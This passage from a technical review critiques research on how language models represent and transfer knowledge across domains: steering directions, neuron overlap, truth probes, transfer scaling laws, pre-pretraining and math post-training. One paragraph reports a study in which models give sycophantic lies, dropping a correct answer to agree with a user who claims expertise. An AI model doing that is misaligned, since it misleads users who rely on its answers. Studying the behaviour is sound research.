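$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

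They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the rest of the world. With a separate map for each domain and level, Llama 3.1 8B had a decoding accuracy of 0.75 and a causal success of 0.56. Shuffling the parents reduced the accuracy to 0.007, and random directions of the same length steered the model 0.1% of the time.

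Within a domain, steering also affected higher levels of the hierarchy. After the researchers steered Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia when asked about each level separately. Across edits that crossed continents, like this one, the model's answer changed in 30% of cases for country, 56% for region and 63% for continent. The continent changed more often than the country, which is hard to explain if the model first determines the country and then derives the continent from it.

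Sharing a map across domains reduced steering success more than decoding accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and levels still had an accuracy of 0.66, but causal success fell to 0.36. Causal success rose to 0.51 with one map per domain, but only to 0.38 with one map per level, shared across domains. Sakata and colleagues also fitted maps in one domain and applied them to another. These maps still decoded many parents correctly, but steering with them usually worked much less well, and for some pairs of domains it almost never worked.

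The results for the other models are less dramatic.

| Model | Accuracy, separate maps | Accuracy, global map | Causal success, separate maps | Causal success, global map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B lost much of its causal success. The comparison also puts the global map at a disadvantage, because its training items included some that the model could not answer and each fit used at most eight examples to cover twelve combinations of domain and level. The result is therefore weak evidence that steering generally needs domain-specific directions. Applying one domain's map to another domain is a more direct test, though it too can miss a direction that works in both.

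### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

Sakata and colleagues next compared how the domains are organised internally. Measures such as CKA need matching inputs, which these domains lack (no city corresponds to Lionel Messi, for example), so the team used persistent homology, which compares clouds of points without matching them. The method places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, their points join the same group, and chains of balls can close into loops that later fill in. A persistence diagram lists the radii at which groups and loops appear and disappear.

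Suppose six cities, two from each of three countries, lie on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The cities within each country merge at radius 0.5, and the three countries merge at 4.5. Six athletes from three sports would have the same diagram if they had the same spacing, even on a line perpendicular to the cities' line.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the entries of one diagram have to move to match those of another. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 1.88 between two of the five domains and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and nouns from four ordinary text collections, such as film reviews.

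This is evidence for a similar shape, but the baselines are not ideal. The hierarchy vectors had been passed through the fitted map, averaged and scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns' vectors came straight from the network. Persistence diagrams depend on scale, so the processing may explain part of the difference. A better baseline would apply the same processing to a relation without a hierarchy, such as countries and their currencies.

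### Why readable information may not control the answer

In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms had an accuracy of 0.76 or more but a causal success of only 0.12. Steering too late in the network may explain some of this gap. When Sakata and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B only at layers 1 to 10, causal success was 0.40, but at layers 12 to 21 it was 0.04. By those later layers, the network may have already passed the information on to later tokens, so changing it at its old position would no longer matter, even if it could still be read there.

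Prompt format also affected causal success. In Llama 3.1 8B, causal success averaged 0.80 with lists of plain statements ("Tokyo is part of Japan") and 0.56 with multiple-choice questions, while accuracy hardly differed. The instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in accuracy and 0.07 to 0.10 lower in causal success than the base versions, so post-training slightly widened the gap between the two measures.

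Ding and Zhang found a larger effect of format in their fictional worlds. A probe could read the direction of cause and effect, but the models' Yes or No answers often contradicted it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% with the ordinary question and 98.8% when it had to choose between two options with arrows pointing in opposite directions. The model can evidently use the information, but often doesn't when asked the ordinary question.

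They also took 42 questions that this model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at a late layer with the activation from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57% of the answers. But a whole activation near the output also carries the answer the model was about to give to the commonsense question, so the experiment does not isolate the causal direction.

The probe transferred unevenly. It averaged 67% accuracy when fitted on one wording and applied to another. On a second set of causal questions, it was right 84% to 91% of the time at layer 24 but only 51% to 61% at layer 16. An experimenter who tested only layer 16 would have reported that the probe failed to transfer.

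Steering along a direction can also fail because the direction overlaps with other activity the network uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors on medical questions. Erasing the decodable concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the model did use some of what was erased, but about 88% of the signal overlapped with task-relevant activity. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with how much steering helped ($r = -0.002$).

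Decoding can also miss a feature that the network uses. A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that steered models with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens gave incoherent words. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations. The paper suggests that these vectors encode an instruction to compute something, not the answer, which would explain why trying to decode an answer failed.

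### Failed transfer of truth probes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes for truth transfer across domains in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts or facts within fiction, worked well on the other four. They largely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. On these lies, their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

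A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a failed transfer between two domains does not rule out a direction that works in both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on single tasks failed on others, but training on more than 40 datasets helped.

The joint probe may not have found a single feature for truth. Suppose a network encodes truth about geography as $\pm 1$ on one axis and truth about ethics as $\pm 1$ on another. The diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ separates true from false in both domains, even though the network represents them separately. The steering results are consistent with this. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made performance slightly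 worse.

### Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

The largest study of separation between domains, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), examines neurons instead of directions. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, grouped by the brain network that each is thought to engage in humans: 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (including arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks.

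Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching each one in turn:

$$\text{score} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation, and the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit change in $z$. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4.

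For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that belong to either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two tasks with 2,000 neurons each would therefore share about 460 if they were in the same domain and about 120 if they were not.

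They then replaced the activations of neurons selected for one task with those from the other prompt of the pair while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was clearest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points across domains, a difference that was not statistically significant.

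The size of the losses depends on what replaces the neurons' activations, because activations from the other prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. When average activations were used in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 8.0 points instead of 32.9, and the loss within physical reasoning was 1.8 instead of 14.9. Losses across domains were at most 1 point. Losses were therefore still larger within a domain than across domains, but the model could do most of these tasks without the neurons' usual signal.

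#### Two checks on the grouping

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which handles the language tasks reasonably well but fails the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This makes it unlikely that the method would produce the four groups regardless of the network. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, so there was little task-specific computation to find.

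Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which alone might produce the groups. To check this, the researchers also clustered the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of text similarity. They measured how well each clustering matched the four domains with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best text measure scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure of text similarity.

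These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. The attribution scores come from the last token before the answer, so neurons that promote numbers in general could be counted as arithmetic neurons. This cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since formal reasoning also includes logic and code questions whose answers are words. Repeating the analysis with the same answer words in every domain would properly test this explanation.

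### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Earlier work identified a small set of "hallucination neurons", under 0.1% of the total, whose activity predicts when a model will answer wrongly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on neuron activity in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, across six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains.

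Law and science were a partial exception, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning. But both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, whereas the tasks in the others include giving a short factual answer, classifying the sentiment of a financial statement and deciding whether code has a vulnerability. A classifier may partly learn which kind of answer tends to be wrong. If a model answers "yes" too often on code but its "yes" answers on morals are usually right, neurons associated with "yes" would predict errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. That could explain why one classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgement, far below chance.

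The selected neurons also changed when the researchers retrained a classifier with another random seed. The old and new sets overlapped by only 47% on average, so finding different neurons in two domains is not good evidence of different mechanisms. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, so they did not appear to control the errors. The study shows that this way of detecting errors transfers poorly, but it provides little evidence about what causes them.

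### How far these results conflict with reuse

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "domain". Feucht and colleagues treat months, weekdays, hours and sums as different domains, but all four would probably count as formal reasoning in the study of 46 tasks. The large losses within formal reasoning are evidence of reuse, because the neurons were identified on one task and the loss occurred on another. A real conflict would require evidence that, for example, social reasoning also depends on the addition neurons, and no published finding suggests that it does.

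The results also depend on the 0.1% cutoff. The next table shows the average overlap for the six models and, for Qwen2.5-32B only, the accuracy lost when Han and colleagues replaced the selected activations. The column for random sets shows the overlap expected by chance.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
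|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 5% of the neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them, and replacing neurons from another domain lowers performance by 16.6 points. So the most important neurons are fairly specialised, but tasks in different domains also depend on many of the same less important ones. Even the 3.0% overlap at the original cutoff is about 60 times the overlap expected between random sets.

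Two tasks can also share an important mechanism even when their overlap is small. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a 0.1% cutoff would select 459 per task. If two tasks shared only the 28 addition neurons, their overlap would be 28/890, or 3.1%, almost exactly the average that Han and colleagues found across domains.

Two tasks can also share a subspace without sharing neurons. If one neuron computes a sum for months and another computes it for hours, but both write the result along the same direction in the residual stream, later layers can use it in the same way. Conversely, one neuron can contribute to two subspaces that otherwise have nothing in common. Low neuron overlap is therefore poor evidence against a shared representation, and patching between tasks is the better test.

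The concept hierarchies are harder to reconcile with reuse, because Sakata and colleagues did test directions, partly in the same Llama model. But addition is a rule that works for any pair of numbers, whereas the model has to memorise that Tokyo is in Japan and that Messi plays soccer. Any network that can tell "part of Japan" from "is a soccer player" needs different directions for them. The hierarchy results are more like the last step of the calendar questions, where the model converts a sum into a month, than like the shared addition.

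The similar shape of the hierarchies is not reuse either. Later layers can process two domains with the same weights when both use the same directions, as months and sums do. If the domains have the same shape but use different directions, those weights would generally respond to one domain and not the other, unless the network has some way to map one set of directions to the other.

One experiment on Llama-3.1-8B could settle how much of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the domains and the cutoff. Researchers would add the calendar and clock questions to the 46 tasks, rank the neurons for each task, and switch off the 28 addition neurons. If accuracy dropped on arithmetic and calendar questions but not on physical or social ones, the two sets of findings would be consistent. If it also dropped on physical reasoning, the top 0.1% cutoff would have hidden some sharing between domains.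 Researchers would also patch sums into code questions that print a sum, to test whether tasks with few neurons in common still share a subspace.

The hierarchies need a different test that doesn't depend on memorised facts. The prompt could state invented facts, such as that Velm is a town in Orrin and that a tarrow is a kind of brisk, so that the model has to look up the parent in the text. If activity from the question about Velm could then make the model look up the parent in the question about the tarrow, the step from an item to its parent would be shared, and the domain-specific directions would belong to the stored facts.

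## Pre-training experiments: transfer measured in units of data

Finding out whether practising sums made a model better at months requires comparing copies of a network trained with and without the source domain, which patching cannot do. Researchers usually compare the copies' loss on the target domain. For language models, loss is the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. But a drop in loss of 0.1 is hard to interpret, because it might take a little extra data in one domain and a huge amount in another. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) therefore measured transfer by the amount of target data that pre-training saves.

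### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had already trained on ordinary text. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python, and a model of the same size that starts from random weights needs $D_E$ characters to reach the same loss. The effective data transferred is the difference:

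$$D_T = D_E - D_F$$

When Python was scarce, a simple power law fitted the results well:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding token and position embeddings, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. For transfer from text to Python, $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. Then $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{0.38}$ is about 774, so

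$$D_T \approx 1.9 \times 10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

The law predicts that pre-training on text was equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the Python the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues describe the measured ratio as approximately 1,000, so the law underestimates it by a factor of about two in this case.

Ten times as much Python would multiply $D_T$ by only 1.5, and the ratio would fall from 475 to about 72. Ten times as many parameters would multiply $D_T$ by 2.4, so the same pre-training transfers more to larger models.

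Replacing half of the text with code in other programming languages changed $k$ to $2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha$ to 0.096, but left $\beta$ at 0.38. In the example, this raises $D_T$ to about 550 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ measures how close the source is to the target, while $\beta$ depends only on the architecture and the target, but two sources and one target are limited evidence for this.

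The law covers only the low-data regime, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than 10% of the data a model needs to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. With more data, transfer can become negative. Models with 1 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did better when they started from random weights than when they were pre-trained. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pre-training seems to leave the weights in a state that small models struggle to recover from. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it.

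### The transfer gap

Effective data transferred measures what past pre-training was worth, not how much more of it would help. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed this by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints from the pre-training of one language model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, on five datasets. He fitted the loss with

$$L(p, f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

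where $p$ is the number of pre-training steps, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents are not the same quantities as in the previous law. As pre-training continues, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero and only $G$, the transfer gap, remains in the brackets. More pre-training cannot reduce that part of the loss, but more target data can.

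The table gives the fitted gaps. The other columns apply the law at step 143,000, the end of Pythia's pre-training. They show how much of the loss above $E$ would disappear with unlimited further pre-training, and how much with twice the target data.

| Target data | Transfer gap $G$ | Unlimited further pre-training | Twice the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 2% | 8% |
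| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 18% | 10% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 2% | 15% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 4% |

The gap is small for the mathematics papers, so a developer should consider more pre-training before collecting more papers. The invented biographies are set in a fictional universe and have a large gap. Further pre-training would hardly help with them, so the developer needs more biographies.

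The cat genome breaks this pattern. Barnett expected a large gap, since DNA has little in common with text, and attributes the small one to the genome's high irreducible loss ($E = 2.68$). Any model can learn only a little from the sequence, so a lack of relevant pre-training adds little loss. Because the gap measures loss, it only partly reflects the distance between domains. Even the Enron emails, which were part of Pythia's pre-training data, have a slightly larger gap than the genome. Comparing $G$ with the remaining pre-training term, as the table does, is therefore more informative than looking at $G$ alone.

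### Transfer between many domains

With several domains, each can be a source for all the others. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, studied six kinds of medical scan, such as abdominal CT and brain MRI. Their networks learned by reconstructing scans with 75% of the image hidden. When a network trains on $T$ samples from domain $i$ alone, its loss on that domain is

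$$L_i(T) = E_i + \frac{C_i}{T^{\beta_i}}$$

If all the samples come from domain $j$ instead, the law replaces $T$ with $\tau_{ij}T$. A coefficient of 0.5 means that 1,000 scans from $j$ are worth 500 from $i$. The coefficients for all pairs form a transfer matrix, and for a mixture in which domain $j$ has the share $h_j$, the effective budget for domain $i$ is

$$T_{\text{eff},i} = T \sum_j \tau_{ij} h_j$$

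For example, in a mixture of 100,000 samples chosen with this law, only 5,000 were abdominal MRI. Abdominal CT contributed the equivalent of 11,139 more abdominal MRI samples, and the remaining four domains added 4,789, for an effective budget of 20,928. Head-and-neck PET gained so little from the other domains that it received 56% of the mixture.

The coefficients in the matrix depend on which domain is the source. T2 brain MRI has a coefficient of 0.49 as a source for abdominal CT, but the coefficient in the other direction is 0.35. There are at least two reasons to expect such differences. First, one domain may train more of the skills that the other needs. For example, a model trained on months questions adds only fairly small numbers, while one trained on sums up to 100 adds those and many more, though it learns nothing about the names of months. Second, the coefficients use different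 units, since each expresses a gain in samples of its own target domain. Where loss falls slowly with more data, even a small reduction in loss corresponds to many samples.

The study's evidence for asymmetric transfer is weaker than its phrase "strongly asymmetric" suggests. In nine of the 15 pairs, the coefficients implied by its effective budgets are the same in both directions to two decimal places. For abdominal CT and MRI, the paper's values are also inconsistent about which direction is stronger.

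Choosing the mixture with the matrix lowered the loss. A mixture proportional to the size of each dataset had a 58% higher loss with 50,000 samples, but only a 4% higher loss with 200,000. The matrix does not explain these gains well, however. With 100,000 samples, the proportional mixture gave five of the six domains a larger effective budget than the optimised mixture did, so by the law it should have had a lower loss on those five, but its loss was higher on all six.

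### Training on data without words

Text and Python share many words, since programmers write comments and name variables in English. Pre-training on text could therefore reduce the amount of Python data a model needs without teaching it anything about programming. To remove most of this overlap, several groups trained language models on artificial data before training them on text, a stage they call pre-pretraining.

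In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on sequences of brackets as well as text. In the language k-Dyck, brackets of $k$ types must close in the right order, as in "([{}])". In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". To predict the next bracket, a network has to track dependencies over a distance, as it does when matching a verb to its subject. A model with 1 billion parameters that trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. It needed 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

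*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) puts the corresponding improvement in loss at only around 0.6%. Loss falls so slowly late in training that matching even a small improvement takes much more data, so token savings look more impressive than the underlying change in performance.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trained models on data generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a sequence or removing its duplicates. With as few as 2 million tokens of this artificial data, models reached the same loss using 55% of the usual web text or 67% of the usual code. For informal mathematics, they needed 86% of the usual data and about 10 million artificial tokens. An earlier study of small models, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that artificial data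 could prepare a model for multiplication better than web text did.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of grids whose cells change step by step. Each cell has one of ten values, and a small neural network with random weights computes its next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. The weights, and so the rule, differ for each sequence, so a model must work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one well. After first training on 164 million tokens of this data, models with up to 3 billion parameters ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text, code and mathematics. Models that skipped this stage needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to do equally well.

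#### Ruling out simpler explanations

Hu and colleagues found that pre-pretraining on random strings made the later loss on text higher than no pre-pretraining at all, so extra training does not always help. They also generated sequences that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but did not follow its rule. Matching longer runs helped more, but none of these sequences worked as well as k-Shuffle Dyck itself. Short-range statistics therefore explain at most part of the benefit.

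In models with 160 million parameters, the loss on text was lowest after 500 steps of training on crossing brackets and rose with more steps. This is another reason to doubt that artificial data substitute for text at a fixed rate.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues ran similar controls on small transformers later trained on tasks such as addition and retrieving a value from a long list. Shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit, and so did shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit therefore depends on structure in both the data and the weights, at least on these tasks.

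#### Attention or MLPs

Hu and colleagues took a model trained on brackets and identified the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. They then trained the whole model on text. Afterwards, they kept only those heads and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages. The model predicted text and judged grammar better this way than when they kept random halves or the opposite half. The heads that mattered for brackets also mattered for text, but they may not have performed the same operation in both.

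For cellular automata, too, most of the benefit came from the attention layers. When Lee, Han and colleagues reset parts of the network to random weights before training on text or code, resetting attention did the most damage. Keeping the MLPs made no difference for code and hurt performance on web text. Training on the automata also produced many induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. This mechanism is useful in almost any domain, so it is a plausible candidate for what transfers. However, the researchers counted these heads before the models had seen any text, and compared them with heads in untrained networks.

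Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues reached the same conclusion about attention for pure code but the opposite one for natural language. Transferring only the MLPs cut the web text needed to 42% of the usual amount, compared with 55% for the whole network. The two studies used different artificial data and different models, so both results could be right. In that case, no single component carries the benefit of artificial data in general.

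### How well the savings hold up

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with two tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and three random seeds. For the smallest models, they compared 48 combinations of natural language, tokeniser and type of bracket data. Brackets reduced the number of tokens needed with all three seeds in 20 combinations and increased it with all three in 6. In the other 22, they reduced it with some seeds and increased it with others. The savings were most reliable in English, the language in which Hu and colleagues first reported them, where they appeared with all three seeds in seven of eight combinations.

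Riazhskykh and colleagues also predicted that if crossing brackets teach a network to handle crossing dependencies between words, they should help most in languages where such dependencies are common. They found no stable relationship between how common the dependencies were and how much the brackets helped. The test covered only six languages and used a noisy measure of savings, but the result counts against the most natural account of what the brackets teach.

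Stern and colleagues raised a more serious problem, about the baseline. They first reproduced the cellular-automata result in a 400-million-parameter model, with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the scale of the initial token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the network, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and the two models became indistinguishable.

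Lee, Han and colleagues had tried to rule out initialisation as the explanation. In their test, training on automata reduced perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32, while two ways of setting the initial weights without that training reduced it only to 17.77 and 17.81. These controls show that the two substitutes fail, but not that the original baseline was good. Stern and colleagues did not retune the number of automata tokens for the new initialisation, so their reproduction alone does not show that training on automata is useless.

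Their other experiments tuned each method separately. When artificial data was added to a fixed amount of text, brackets and automata still beat the best baseline with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with 1 billion. When artificial data and text shared a fixed computing budget, brackets and automata never gave a lower loss on text than using the whole budget on text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the model had to read them repeatedly.

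Stern and colleagues also measured how well models retained what they had learned from the artificial data. Loss on brackets, automata and code began to rise as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text. Losing the ability to predict brackets does not prove that the useful mechanisms are gone, since a network could keep an attention head and use it differently. Still, if the benefit came mainly from a retained skill, retaining that skill better should improve text prediction more.

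Their largest model had 881 million parameters, so they did not test the gains reported at 3 billion. Even so, I would not use the published savings of 33% or 45% to estimate how much less text a developer would need. The evidence for a benefit is much stronger when text is scarce.

### Other reasons for saved data

A large $D_T$ can come from a poor baseline as well as a good source. Hernandez and colleagues used settings suited to training on text, and on small datasets training ended before the learning rate finished its initial rise. If this hurt the models that started from random weights more than the pre-trained ones, the measured transfer would be too high. Pre-training can also move the weights to values from which later training works better, whatever the target. The controls with shuffled weights rule out some versions of this explanation, but not one that depends on the precise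 arrangement of the weights.

Shared vocabulary and general statistics could also explain the transfer in the text-to-Python experiments. A model trained on English already has useful representations of words such as "print" and "return", and already assigns higher probability to recently used words. The bracket and automata experiments largely rule out shared vocabulary, because their artificial data contain no words. But transfer in those experiments could still come from very general skills, such as attending to recent tokens, which are very different from the kind of shared mechanism that adds six months to August.

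Savings measured in loss can also hide differences in what the networks learned. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) compared models trained first on formal logical derivations, brackets or simple algorithms, and then on more than 100 billion tokens of text. Logic and brackets both gave a final perplexity of 11.074, about 1% below the 11.183 of the model trained only on text. But on 17 tasks testing skills such as morphology and reading comprehension, average accuracy was 87.4% after logic, 80.3% after brackets and 77.3% with text alone. The logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with artificial pre-training reached 80%, which favours those models and may exaggerate the lead of the best one.

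## Post-training experiments: training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers can post-train a language model on mathematics alone and then test it on code or medicine, but its pre-training data already covered both, along with nearly every other subject. If its medical score rises after the mathematics training, the model may have learned something new, or it may only be making better use of what it learned in pre-training.

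### Two ways of training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 open models that do well in mathematics and compared each with the model its developers had started from. They give detailed results for nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning and six trained by reinforcement learning. All nine fine-tuned models had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had improved.

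However, all six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which have had only pre-training, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as instruction-tuned models. A model that already follows instructions well can lose more of that ability during further training.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger teacher model wrote solutions, and the copies learned to imitate those with correct final answers. The teacher reasoned at length before answering ("thinking" mode) in one version but not in the other.

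For reinforcement learning, they used only the correct answers and a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the problem provides no signal. The method can therefore only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally.

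The average score on four non-reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning. It fell to 21.1 after fine-tuning on the thinking teacher's solutions and to 29.0 after fine-tuning on the other solutions. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for fine-tuning, so the experiment compares two typical training recipes, and reinforcement learning alone may not explain the whole gap.

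Huan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes the model more. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model chose 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked lower, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", while the reinforcement-learning model chose 14 such tokens.

Their evidence about internal representations is less convincing. They projected each model's activations onto the two directions of greatest variation and measured how far the average position had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning on the thinking teacher's solutions. The shifts were almost equal, but the first model's score improved and the second's fell by more than half.

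### The Transferability Index

To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues divided their benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning. They first averaged the relative gains within each group. For a group of $n$ benchmarks, with scores $u_b$ before training and $v_b$ after it, the average gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_b}{u_b} - 1\right)$$

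The Transferability Index for other reasoning is then

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

and the index for non-reasoning tasks is defined in the same way. A positive value means positive transfer, provided that the model improved at mathematics.

These are the published scores behind the index for the reinforcement-learning model.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative gain |
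|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 0.37 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 5.11 |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 0.07 |

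The average gain is 1.76 in mathematics and 1.48 in other reasoning, so the index is about 84 (the paper prints 79.6). Nearly all of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench. Without it, that average gain falls to 0.26 and the index to about 15. The paper also wrongly gives the average score for other reasoning as 60.0, when the mean of the four scores is 51.0.

The starting score of 10.7 on ACPBench may not reflect the model's ability to plan. A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports 54.3 for the same base model on the same benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference, but a model can score very low on a benchmark if it does not put its answers in the expected format. If the starting score were 54.3, the index would be about 14.

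Leaving out ACPBench also changes the comparison between the training methods.

| Training | Gain in mathematics | Index for other reasoning | Same, without ACPBench | Index for non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 84 | 15 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning, thinking teacher | 1.57 | 86 | 0 | −41 |
| Fine-tuning, other teacher | 0.18 | 742 | −25 | −250 |

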